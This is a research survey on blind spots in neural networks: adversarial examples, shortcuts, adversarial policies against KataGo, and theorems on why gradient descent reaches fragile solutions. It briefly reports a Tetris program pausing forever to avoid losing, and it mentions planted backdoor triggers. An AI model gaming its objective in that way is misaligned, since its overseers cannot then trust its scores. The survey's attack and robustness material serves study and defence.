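# Blind spots in AI systems trained by gradient descent or search: evidence, causes, detection and prevention

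## What blind spots are and how training could leave them

A blind spot in an AI system is a class of inputs or situations on which the system fails systematically although it does well on the rest of its task. For example, an image classifier might label nearly every photograph correctly but fail whenever a cow stands on a beach. For image models, *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) formally defines a blind spot as a coherent set of images $\Psi$ (one that a person could describe in a phrase) within the data $D$, such that $p(f,\Psi) \ll p(f, D\setminus\Psi)$, where $f$ is the model and $p$ measures its performance. Under this definition, a model that performs equally badly on all images has no blind spots.

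Engineers build most of today's AI systems by running a procedure that improves a score. Researchers disagree about whether such procedures routinely leave blind spots, and about why they would.

### What training improves

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, multiplies and adds them in layers with a simple non-linear step in between, and outputs another list, such as a probability for each possible label. We write it as $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is all the weights. The layout of the layers is called the architecture. Training normally keeps the architecture fixed and changes the weights, which start out random.

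A loss function measures how bad an output is. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It is zero when the network puts full confidence in the right answer, and it grows without limit as that confidence falls towards zero. Training tries to make the average loss over $N$ examples small:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

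Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each weight, how fast the average loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The procedure moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size, and then repeats. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called "stochastic" gradient descent. Such a procedure is called an optimiser.

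Because training minimizes the average loss, it can leave a model wrong on rare inputs. If a class of inputs makes up one in ten thousand training examples, a model can get all of them wrong and lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Inputs that never occur in the data don't affect the average. Developers test the model on held-out examples, but these normally come from the same source as the training data and so have the same omissions. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a model needs to be roughly right only on the inputs that make up most of the test distribution to get a high average score.

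Someone who expects an opponent needs a different quantity. Let $h$ be the classifier, $g$ the correct labelling and $X$ a random input. The ordinary error is $P(h(X)\neq g(X))$. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, set beside it a robust error,

$$P\big(\exists z,\ \|z\|\le\varepsilon:\ h(X+z)\neq g(X+z)\big),$$

which is the chance that some change $z$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, makes the classifier wrong. The ordinary error describes the average case, performance over typical inputs. The robust error describes a worst case, performance on the inputs chosen to be hardest for the system, here within a small distance of each typical one. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right even after the worst allowed change. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs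 that survive. That makes the published figure an upper bound, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note.

The gap between the two quantities became a research subject with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing. For every image they tried, they found a change that was barely visible. In one example, the network labelled a whole row of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled other networks that they had trained from scratch on separate data. They named these inputs adversarial examples and wrote of "intrinsic blind spots".

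A network's average and worst-case performance can differ greatly. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, but changes about a sixteenth as large, crafted to cause errors, reduced accuracy to zero.

### Three meanings of "search"

Some AI systems are trained by search instead of, or as well as, gradient descent, and "search" covers several procedures. Evolutionary search generates many candidate designs, scores them, keeps the best, makes randomly altered copies of those, and repeats, so it needs a score but no gradient. Self-play trains a game program on games against copies of itself, so the training data consist of the positions those copies reach. A strategy that no copy tries contributes nothing to the average that training optimizes.

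Before a program moves, it can use tree search to examine possible continuations, the replies to them and the replies to those, as a branching tree. A network typically estimates which branches are worth exploring and how good the resulting positions are. The number of positions examined is called the number of visits, and more visits mean stronger play. Tree search adds computation when the system is used, unlike self-play and evolutionary search, which shape the system itself, although many game programs also run tree search during their self-play games.

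In games, exploitability measures worst-case performance as how much the best possible opponent can win from a player whose strategy is fixed. A program can beat every human and every earlier program and still be highly exploitable.

### Kinds of gap, and things that resemble them

An adversarial weakness is a gap that an opponent can find and use. In image recognition, the standard case is the adversarial example, an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong but a person would not. In games, it is the adversarial policy, a player trained to beat one particular opponent by drawing out its mistakes. Such a player is often weak against anyone else. Researchers built an adversarial policy that defeats KataGo, a superhuman Go program.

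A shortcut is a cue that a model learns to rely on and that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind but no better than chance when the shapes were moved. They also describe a pneumonia detector that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and that relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Scans from a new hospital exposed the problem without anyone trying to make the detector fail.

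A capability gap is a skill that a system lacks even though it has others that seem harder, whether or not anyone exploits the gap. For example, current language models that solve very hard problems still miss some questions that nearly everyone finds easy. One measure of this is the reliability floor, the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly on every repeated try and every close variant.

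The kinds of blind spot overlap. Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a result of shortcuts, because the tiny changes to the input alter patterns that really do predict the label.

Backdoors look like blind spots from the outside, but somebody plants them deliberately. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), compiled for the US standards institute NIST, describes an attacker tampering with training so that a chosen pattern, such as a square of white pixels, triggers a chosen behaviour. Backdoors prove that a network can perform normally while containing a hidden weakness, but they are poor evidence about which weaknesses training leaves when nobody has tampered with it.

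Random error is harder to separate from a blind spot. A language model samples its answers, so it may get the same question right once and wrong the next time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that scatters, and define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. A low value means that most of the error repeats, as it would with a blind spot, but *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a problem with the measure. When each sample is a single definite answer, the "central" answer in the calculation is almost entirely the most common one. If that answer is correct, the bias vanishes and all the remaining error counts as variance, whether the model is wrong once in a hundred tries or forty times.

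Scatter is also measured on single questions, while a blind spot covers a class of questions. A model that guesses at random on one type of question and answers everything else correctly clearly has a blind spot, even though its errors on any single question are mostly scatter. Failures amount to a blind spot when they are concentrated in a class that one can describe beforehand and test again.

Lastly, a system may exploit a badly written objective. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and they count this "reward hacking" among shortcuts. It is better treated separately here, because the original score counts the paused game as a success, whereas the loss used to train a classifier counts a mislabelled cow on a beach as an error. The fault in the Tetris case is in the score, so a better optimiser would not fix it and would only find the pause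 sooner.

### Four candidate causes

Bubeck and colleagues listed four mutually exclusive explanations for adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists; finding one takes too much data; there is enough data but the computation is intractable; or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The causes below loosely follow that list, with changes to cover shortcuts and capability gaps, but they can act together.

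The simplest candidate explanation for a blind spot is that the training data contain few examples from some region of inputs. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) observe that models trained on labelled examples often make systematic errors on rare subsets of the data. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists a related hypothesis, "data incompletion", which holds that adversarial examples are improbable corner cases that test sets hardly cover. A robust classifier can also need more training data than one that is merely accurate. Bubeck and colleagues cite a model by Schmidt and colleagues with two well-separated clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, where an ordinary classifier needs only one example and a robust one needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}$. Bubeck and colleagues also prove that if a robust classifier exists and computing time is unlimited, the number of examples needed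 to find it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. But that result concerns small changes to inputs of the kind the data contain, so it doesn't apply to regions the data leave out.

The optimiser may also settle on a fragile solution when the data permit a sound one. At least three rules fit the stars and moons: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). The network learned location. A training method's tendency to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well is called its implicit bias. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that stochastic gradient descent favours simple functions, and that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has one simple predictor. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to "non-robust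 features", patterns that predict the label very well but that a slight change can destroy. Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap and interfere.

On the third account, a robust solution exists and the data contain enough information to identify it, but the optimiser cannot find it. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task with this property. A simple linear rule classifies unaltered inputs correctly, and a modest number of examples is enough to determine a classifier that withstands large changes to the input. Yet any algorithm that uses the data only through averages, as stochastic gradient descent does, needs a number of queries exponential in the dimension to find a classifier that withstands even small changes. The task is artificial, and the proof does not establish whether the same is true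 of photographs or Go positions.

The most pessimistic candidate is that any classifier in high dimensions is fragile. In a space with very many dimensions, nearly all points of a large region can lie close to its edge. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate a theorem of Shafahi and colleagues for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. If a classifier assigns less than half of the space to a class, then a random member of that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

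$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U$ is the highest density the class reaches anywhere. For a class spread evenly over the space, $U=1$, and a distance of 1 already catches more than 99% of points. The diagonal of the space for a small colour image of 3,072 values is about 55.

The theorem's bound depends on $U$. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes and found that real image classes occupy a smaller and smaller part of the space as resolution rises. $U$ then grows exponentially, and the bound can become uninformative. Attacks nevertheless got easier at higher resolution, and the researchers leave open whether geometry or network architecture is responsible. The theorem is also hard to reconcile with human vision. Bubeck and colleagues point out that humans seem to classify images robustly, which suggests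 that a robust classifier exists. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to a different dimension, that of the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class. For one ordinary network this was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of a class. Training can in principle lower that number, so their explanation offers much more hope of reducing the vulnerability.

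The accounts part ways over what should help.

| Cause | More data | New architecture | Changed training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data rarely visit the region | Helps if the examples come from that region; more of the same helps slowly | Little effect | Little effect, unless the method brings in new examples |
| Optimiser prefers fragile solutions | More of the same does little; examples that break the misleading cue help | Helps if it rules out the fragile solution | Helps most |
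| Optimiser cannot find the robust solution | Little effect | Helps only if it builds in part of the answer | Variants of gradient descent fail; a different kind of algorithm might work |
| Any classifier in high dimensions is fragile | No effect | No effect | No effect; only fewer input dimensions or a smaller allowed change would help |

Real interventions rarely fit a single column of the table. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks made against it, supplies examples from neglected regions and also replaces the average-case objective with one closer to the worst case, so its success would fit either of the top two rows. Apparent success also needs checking. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked sound until someone tried a stronger attack, so they call for testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed or retrained with the defence in mind.

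Defences usually succeed only partly, which gives limited evidence about the cause of a blind spot. In 2018 Bubeck and colleagues reported that the best defence then known, a form of adversarial training, had below 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, under changes of around a hundredth of the pixel range. Ordinary models exceeded 95% on unaltered pictures, but an ordinary network can score 0% under attack, as Salvatore and colleagues found with the one they examined. Any accuracy that a defended network keeps is therefore evidence against the explanation in the bottom row, for changes of that size. Any of the other three explanations could account for the accuracy it still loses.

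## Proofs about what gradient descent settles on

For small networks and idealised data, mathematicians can prove which solution gradient descent reaches and how far an attacker must move an input to change the network's output. Such proofs help separate causes that experiments mix together. In the central results, a robust network could fit the training data perfectly, but gradient descent ends at a fragile one that fits equally well. This failure differs from the one on tasks such as computing the parity of many bits, where gradient descent may find no accurate solution.

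### Implicit bias and the margin

Mathematicians understand implicit bias best for classifiers with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, where the sign of the output $f(x)$ is the predicted label. The classifier is right about example $i$ when $y_i f(x_i)$ is positive.

For a linear classifier $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the distance from a correctly classified example to the decision boundary is $y_i f(x_i)/\|w\|$. The margin is the smallest of these distances over the training set. The linear classifier with the largest margin is therefore also the most robust on its training examples.

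Gradient descent tends to increase the margin even though this isn't an explicit objective. With two labels, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Once the classifier gets every example right, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing. The loss falls off exponentially as $yf(x)$ grows, so the examples with the smallest $yf(x)$ come to dominate the gradient. Further training mostly raises those values, and the direction of the weights drifts towards a large margin.

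Something similar happens in networks. Take a network with two layers,

$$N(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max(0,z).$$

Each term is a neuron. It outputs zero until $w_j\cdot x$ exceeds a threshold set by the bias $b_j$, and then rises in a straight line. The function $\sigma$ is called ReLU and is the network's activation function. Write $\theta$ for all the weights and biases together. The maximum-margin problem is then

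$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{such that } y_iN(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Lyu and Li, and then Ji and Telgarsky, proved that if gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) ever gets every training example right, the direction of $\theta$ converges to a stationary point of this problem. Such a point, called a "KKT point" in the literature, satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one.

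The margin in this problem is the size of the outputs relative to the size of the weights. In a linear classifier, that amounts to the distance in input space between the examples and the decision boundary, but a network can have a large margin even when its boundary runs very close to the examples.

### A robust network that training does not find

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this happens for a family of datasets whose inputs have length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions and are nearly perpendicular. A running example has $d=10{,}000$ and $m=3{,}333$ exactly perpendicular inputs of length 100, split as evenly as possible between the labels $+1$ and $-1$. Any two inputs are about 141 apart, so the classes are well separated.

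The first step of the argument is to build a robust network by hand, with one neuron for each example. Neuron $j$ has weights $w_j=2x_j/d$, bias $b_j=-1$ and output weight $v_j=y_j$. On its own example it receives $2-1=1$, and on every other example it receives $-1$ and stays off. The network therefore outputs the right label on every example. If no two inputs have an inner product above $cd$ in absolute value, the general theorem guarantees that flipping an answer takes a step larger than $\frac{1-c}{4}\sqrt d$, which is about 25 here. For exactly perpendicular inputs the actual threshold is 50, because a shorter step cannot switch on any other neuron.

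A much simpler rule also gets every example right. Add up all the examples with their signs, $u=\sum_i y_ix_i$, and classify by the sign of $u\cdot x$. Since the inputs are perpendicular, $u\cdot x_i=y_i d$, and the length of $u$ is $\sqrt{md}$. The distance from each example to the boundary is

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{md}}=\sqrt{d/m}\approx 1.7.$$

The weakness arises because the rule adds up the directions of all 3,333 training examples. A step of 1.7 along $u$ moves the input by only 0.03 in each direction, but these movements add up to $3{,}333\times 0.03 \approx 100$, enough to cancel the example's own length.

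The maximum-margin problem favours small weights, and the robust network needs large ones. Shrinking a neuron's incoming weights and bias and enlarging its output weight by the same factor doesn't change the function, so it is fair to compare the smallest version of each network. For outputs of $\pm1$ on the running example, the linear rule (built from two neurons) needs a sum of squared weights of about 2.3. The robust network needs about 6,700, nearly all because of the biases. Vardi and colleagues also consider a copy of the robust network with the biases removed and the incoming weights halved. This copy still has one neuron per example and needs only about 67, but a step of about 4.9 is enough to change its output from $1$ to $-1$.

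This comparison gives the intuition for the theorem but doesn't prove it, because the theorem covers every stationary point and gradient flow might stop at one that is not the minimum.

### Why one step flips every example

At a stationary point, each neuron's incoming weights have the form

$$w_j=v_j\sum_i \lambda_i\,y_i\,\sigma'_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

where $\sigma'_{ij}$ is 1 if example $i$ switches neuron $j$ on and 0 if it doesn't (exactly at the threshold it can be anything in between). Each neuron is thus a weighted sum of training examples with their signs. When the examples are nearly perpendicular, every neuron with a positive output weight points partly along $u$, and every neuron with a negative output weight points partly against it.

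Subtracting a small multiple of $u$ from an example with label $+1$ lowers the inputs to the positive neurons, so their contribution cannot rise, and raises the inputs to the negative neurons. Some negative neurons may start well below their thresholds, where a rise has no effect, so Vardi and colleagues split the step into two parts. The first is just long enough to bring every negative neuron to its threshold, and the second lowers the output. The negative neurons together must be strong enough to have a substantial effect, because otherwise the network could not have reached $-1$ on the examples with that label. The output therefore goes from $1$ to $-1$ or lower. The same argument works for examples with label $-1$, with the step reversed.

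The length of the step is at most of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}$, where $c$ is now the share of the smaller class. For balanced classes this is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, as for the linear rule. In the running example, the explicit constants in the proof show that a step of at most about 8.7 flips the output of any two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow trains to the limit on these data, whatever its width and initial weights. The hand-built network's output does not flip for steps up to 50.

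The step depends only on the training data, so the same direction works for every example and for every network of this kind trained on that data. This fits the observations that a single perturbation can fool a network on many images and that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Within the theorem's range, more data also makes the network easier to fool, since $\sqrt{d/m}$ shrinks as $m$ grows.

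That range is narrow. The theorem requires

$$m\le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)},$$

where $p$ is the largest inner product, in size, between two different inputs. For perpendicular inputs in 10,000 dimensions this allows 3,333 examples, which is why the running example uses that number. For random inputs of the same length, typical inner products are around 100, and the limit drops to a dozen or so examples. A corollary allows a dataset of any size provided that the examples lying exactly on the margin meet the condition, but it is hard to know beforehand whether they will.

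Vardi and colleagues tested larger datasets by training networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random inputs, with dimension $d$ from 100 to 1,000. Steps well below $\sqrt d$ in length along a single direction still flipped the classification of every example on or within 10% of the margin, and these made up at least 92% of the total. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. They conjecture that the limit on dataset size comes mostly from the method of proof. However, the labels were random, so the networks could only memorize the examples.

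### Clusters and averaged features

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that a network can be fragile even on a task with real structure, where it does more than memorise single points. Their data comes from $k$ clusters. Each cluster has a label and a centre of length $\sqrt d$, the centres are nearly perpendicular, and examples scatter around them. The training set can be arbitrarily large. Gradient flow converges to a network that classifies new examples well, even if it has far more weights than examples. But one small change to the input, the same for all examples up to sign, flips the network's answers on new examples. A robust two-layer network exists here too, so the bias that prevents overfitting also produces the fragility.

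This removes the two most awkward restrictions of the earlier theorem, which covered only training examples and needed fewer of them than dimensions. But the conditions are still strict. With perpendicular centres of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, they allow at most 26 clusters, even if each cluster has a radius of only about 1. If the clusters are as wide as their centres are long, even two clusters require the number of dimensions, $d$, to be at least about 1.4 million.

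Stationary points describe what a network has learned only indirectly. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) followed gradient descent itself on similar data. Starting from small weights, each neuron converges to a nearly equal average of the cluster centres in one class. The network learns no separate features for the clusters, so this is not superposition.

An average is fragile for the same reason as the linear rule in the running example. Each cluster contributes a little, and an attacker can change the input slightly to work against all of them at once. Li and colleagues prove that the trained network fails at distances of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, although a network that is robust up to order $\sqrt d$ exists.

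Li and colleagues then changed only the labels. If each training example is labelled with its cluster instead of just its class, gradient descent learns the individual clusters. Merging the cluster predictions back into two classes gives a classifier whose robustness is of the best possible order, $\sqrt d$, without adversarial training. For instance, one could train a classifier to identify the breed and then report only "cat" or "dog". They report that finer labels also improved robustness in experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

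The clusters are visible in the inputs, and a robust solution to the two-class problem exists. But the two-class loss does not lead gradient descent to separate clusters that share a label, because an average classifies them just as well, so more examples with the same coarse labels would not help.

### A different activation function

The labels are not the only thing one can change. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two-class labels and the clustered data but replaced ReLU with a polynomial version,

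$$\frac{\sigma(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}},$$

where $p=1$ gives back the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $x$ and $w$. With $p=3$, a neuron responds much less to inputs that are not closely aligned with it. Early in training the examples pull each neuron towards them, and with ReLU every example that switches the neuron on pulls equally, so it heads for the class average. With $p=3$ the nearest cluster pulls hardest, and the neuron heads for that cluster's centre.

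Min and Vidal studied $K$ perpendicular cluster centres of length 1. A classifier built from class averages fails against steps of about $1/\sqrt K$, while one built from individual centres withstands steps up to about $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$, however many clusters there are. No classifier could do better, because centres of different classes are $\sqrt2$ apart and the boundary has to pass between them. In the running example, where each "cluster" is a single point, the two distances scale up to 1.7 and 71.

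By 2024, Min and Vidal had proved how robust the two classifiers are and that, on a simplified dataset, neurons are drawn in the predicted directions early in training. That training ends at these classifiers was still a conjecture, although simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions agreed closely with it. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), Min and Vidal proved that gradient flow with the polynomial activation finds an optimally robust classifier without adversarial examples when the data come from clusters of this kind.

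So whether gradient descent is biased towards fragile solutions depends on the network it trains.

### How long convergence takes

Theorems about gradient flow describe where training ends up after unlimited time. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied how quickly gradient descent gets there in close to the smallest possible case, with two ReLU neurons and two training points on a line, at $-1$ and $1$. The most robust boundary is at 0, and in this case the implicit bias leads to it.

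The boundary approaches 0 extremely slowly. Its distance from 0 is a fraction whose numerator settles at a constant that depends on the initial weights, and whose denominator grows only like $\ln t$ after $t$ steps. The error therefore shrinks like $1/\ln t$ for almost every starting point, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion.

Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, which is plausible but unproved. If they are right, long training is not a reliable way to get robustness that exists only in the limit. The same caution applies to fragility in the limit. Vardi and colleagues had to raise the learning rate by 10% every hundred steps to get close to a stationary point in their experiments, and they stopped only when the loss was below $10^{-30}$, which is much further than anyone trains a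 practical network. This objection applies less to the analysis of feature averaging, which covers a finite number of steps.

### Networks that nobody has trained

Another group of proofs covers networks with random weights, such as a network has before training, and estimates how far a given input must move to change the sign of the output. For fully connected networks, where each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, a series of papers had put this distance at about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, which is 1 in the running example, up to constant factors.

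*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extended this to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The proof uses isoperimetry, the fact that if a region covers a fair share of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point on the sphere is close to it. A random network's output is as likely to be positive in one direction as in any other, so the inputs with positive outputs and those with negative outputs normally each cover a fair share of the sphere. Almost every input is therefore close to one whose output has the opposite sign. The proof shows that such an input exists but gives no way to find it.

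*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step on the input changes the sign of the network's output. For typical inputs, the step's length is again of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. This is essentially the shortest distance possible, because even a random linear rule usually needs a step of that order. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, so it covers smooth versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself.

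These results concern architecture and geometry and are weak evidence about trained systems. A random network has not been trained to give correct answers, so "adversarial example" here means only that a perturbation changed the sign of the output. At most, the proofs show that networks start out fragile and that training would have to remove the fragility.

Isoperimetry also does not make every classifier fragile. The argument requires the positive and negative regions to each cover a fair share of the sphere. The hand-built network with one neuron per example has the same 10,000 input dimensions but avoids the problem because it outputs exactly zero on almost the whole sphere. Its positive and negative regions are only small patches around the examples.

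### The claim of a "geometric blind spot"

Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, traces the problem to the training objective. Training on average loss does not penalize a model for using a feature that helps predict the training labels, even if that feature will be useless or misleading later. Rajput calls the remaining sensitivity to such "nuisance" features a geometric blind spot.

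The theorem behind the claim concerns a linear model with normally distributed inputs,

$$y=w_s\cdot s+\rho\, w_n\cdot n+\text{noise},$$

where $s$ is the signal, $n$ is the nuisance and $\rho>0$ is the nuisance's effect on the label. The system has an encoder, which turns the input into an internal representation, and a decoder, which turns that representation into a prediction. The decoder's output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the representation does. Rajput proves that if the system minimises the average squared error, adding a little random noise to the input must move the representation by at least an amount proportional to $\rho^2/L^2$ (measured as an average squared distance).

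In this model the nuisance affects the label, so the best predictor uses it, and a predictor that ignored it would make larger errors. It becomes a nuisance only if that relationship changes after training, and Rajput says this is an interpretation, not part of the theorem. The size of the floor also depends partly on the scale of the representation. Dividing the representation by ten and making the decoder ten times steeper leaves every prediction the same but lowers the floor by a factor of 100.

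The theorem applies only when the nuisance carries information about the label that the signal lacks, which excludes many of the standard examples of shortcuts. In the task with stars and moons, shape alone determines the label, so location adds no information and the theorem gives no lower bound. The pneumonia detector fits better, because the hospital's pneumonia rate helps predict the diagnosis when a scan is ambiguous.

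For deep networks, Rajput offers experiments instead of proofs, and estimates that the theoretical bounds are loose by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in the main experiment. In that experiment, Rajput trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 and measured how spread out each class was in the internal representation, relative to the distances between classes (lower is better). The score was 1.09 with ordinary training and 1.35 with adversarial training, even though adversarial training had cut the network's overall sensitivity to its input by more than 90%. Penalizing how much random noise moves the representation lowered the score to 0.90.

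Rajput had predicted that adversarial training might suppress sensitivity in the direction of the attack and leave it in other directions, and these scores are consistent with that. But the score describes how the classes are laid out, not how easily an attacker succeeds. Under a simple one-step attack, at the largest attack size tested, the network with the noise penalty kept 45.3% accuracy and the ordinary network 44.5%. The ordinary network was only about 70% accurate on unaltered images, and Rajput has not yet compared the penalty with stronger defences. "Geometric blind spot" is a new name for a real limitation of average-loss training. The proof covers one simple case and does not establish that all supervised learning leaves exploitable gaps.

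### Optimiser, architecture or geometry

The results point to different culprits, and all of them are some way from the networks people use.

| Result | Where the fragility comes from | Distance from real networks |
|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues; Frei and colleagues | The optimiser's bias, in ReLU networks | Two layers, nearly perpendicular data, unlimited training time |
| Li and colleagues | The optimiser's bias, combined with coarse labels | Two layers with only one trained, perpendicular clusters, small initial weights |
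| Min and Vidal | The pairing of optimiser and activation function | Two layers, perpendicular clusters, small initial weights |
| Daniely; Daniely and Mehalel | Architecture and high-dimensional geometry | Several layers, but no training |
| Rajput | The objective and the data, whatever the optimiser | Linear model with squared error |

For perpendicular points and clusters, geometry cannot explain the fragility, because a robust classifier exists in the same space. A two-layer ReLU network can represent the robust solution, so its capacity is not the problem. Architecture still matters, however, because the choice of ReLU affects which solution gradient descent finds. The fragility in these cases comes from the combination of optimiser, activation function and labels, and changing either the activation function or the labels is enough to remove it.

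Photographs are much harder to reason about because their classes are not perpendicular clusters and practical networks have many layers. No theorem here covers such a network after training. Min and Vidal tried the polynomial activation on MNIST, training networks of 500 neurons to tell even digits from odd ones. Robustness rose with $p$, and accuracy on unaltered digits rose slightly too. The neurons did not specialise in individual digits, and there was no reason to expect them to, since MNIST does not meet the theory's assumptions about the data. The activation therefore improved robustness on real images without the mechanism that had motivated its use.

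## Experiments on why tiny changes fool image classifiers

For deep networks that classify photographs, researchers rely on experiments in which they change the data, the network or the attack and measure the effect. The main rival explanations for why tiny changes fool these networks are that the networks respond too linearly, that images contain fragile patterns that do predict the label, that networks represent different features in overlapping ways, and that networks assign far too much of the space of possible images to each class.

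### Local linearity

Early guesses blamed extreme non-linearity and overfitting. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for nearly the opposite. Suppose a linear classifier computes the score $w\cdot x$ from $n$ input values, and an attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$. The best attack adds $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. The score then changes by

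$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 input values, weights all about 0.05 in size and $\varepsilon=0.03$, the score moves by about 4.6. Random changes of the same size typically move it by less than 0.1, because most of them cancel. The fragile directions in the theorems on two-layer networks rely on the same arithmetic.

Engineers build deep networks, which are nonlinear overall, from nearly linear parts such as ReLU because these are easier to train. If a network behaves almost linearly around an image, one step computed as though it were exactly linear should be enough to fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with the "fast gradient sign method", which changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the error rate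 was 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a deep network. That is a large change to each pixel, although people can still read the digits. On a photograph, a change of 0.007 misled a much larger network.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, which confidently predicts a class only when the input is close to a stored template. It got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the deep network. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and when they built deeper networks that behaved enough like this to resist attack, gradient descent could not fit even the training data well. They concluded that models that are easy to optimise are also easy to attack.

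Averaging the outputs of twelve separately trained networks hardly helped. Attacks on the whole group still caused a 91.1% error rate, so the weakness isn't a random quirk of individual networks.

Linearity can't be the full explanation. Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one work better than single-step attacks, so curvature must matter too. Linearity also doesn't explain why training puts so much weight on patterns that people cannot see.

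### Training on images with wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that those patterns are informative. They defined a feature as any function $f$ of the image $x$. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. It is non-robust if making the worst small change to each image turns that average negative. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

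Their main experiment started with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. They took each training image, say a dog, altered it slightly until the network called it a cat, and then labelled it "cat". Nearly every label in the resulting training set looks wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

With randomly chosen target classes, the new network classified 63.3% of the normal photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, all images in a class had the same wrong target class, so every dog was labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would label normal photographs of dogs as cats and score close to zero, but the new network scored 43.7%.

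The perturbation is the only thing linking an altered dog image to the label "cat". The new network could recognise real cats, so the perturbations must contain patterns that real cats also have. Perturbations that merely exploited accidents in the first network would not have helped the new one recognise real cats.

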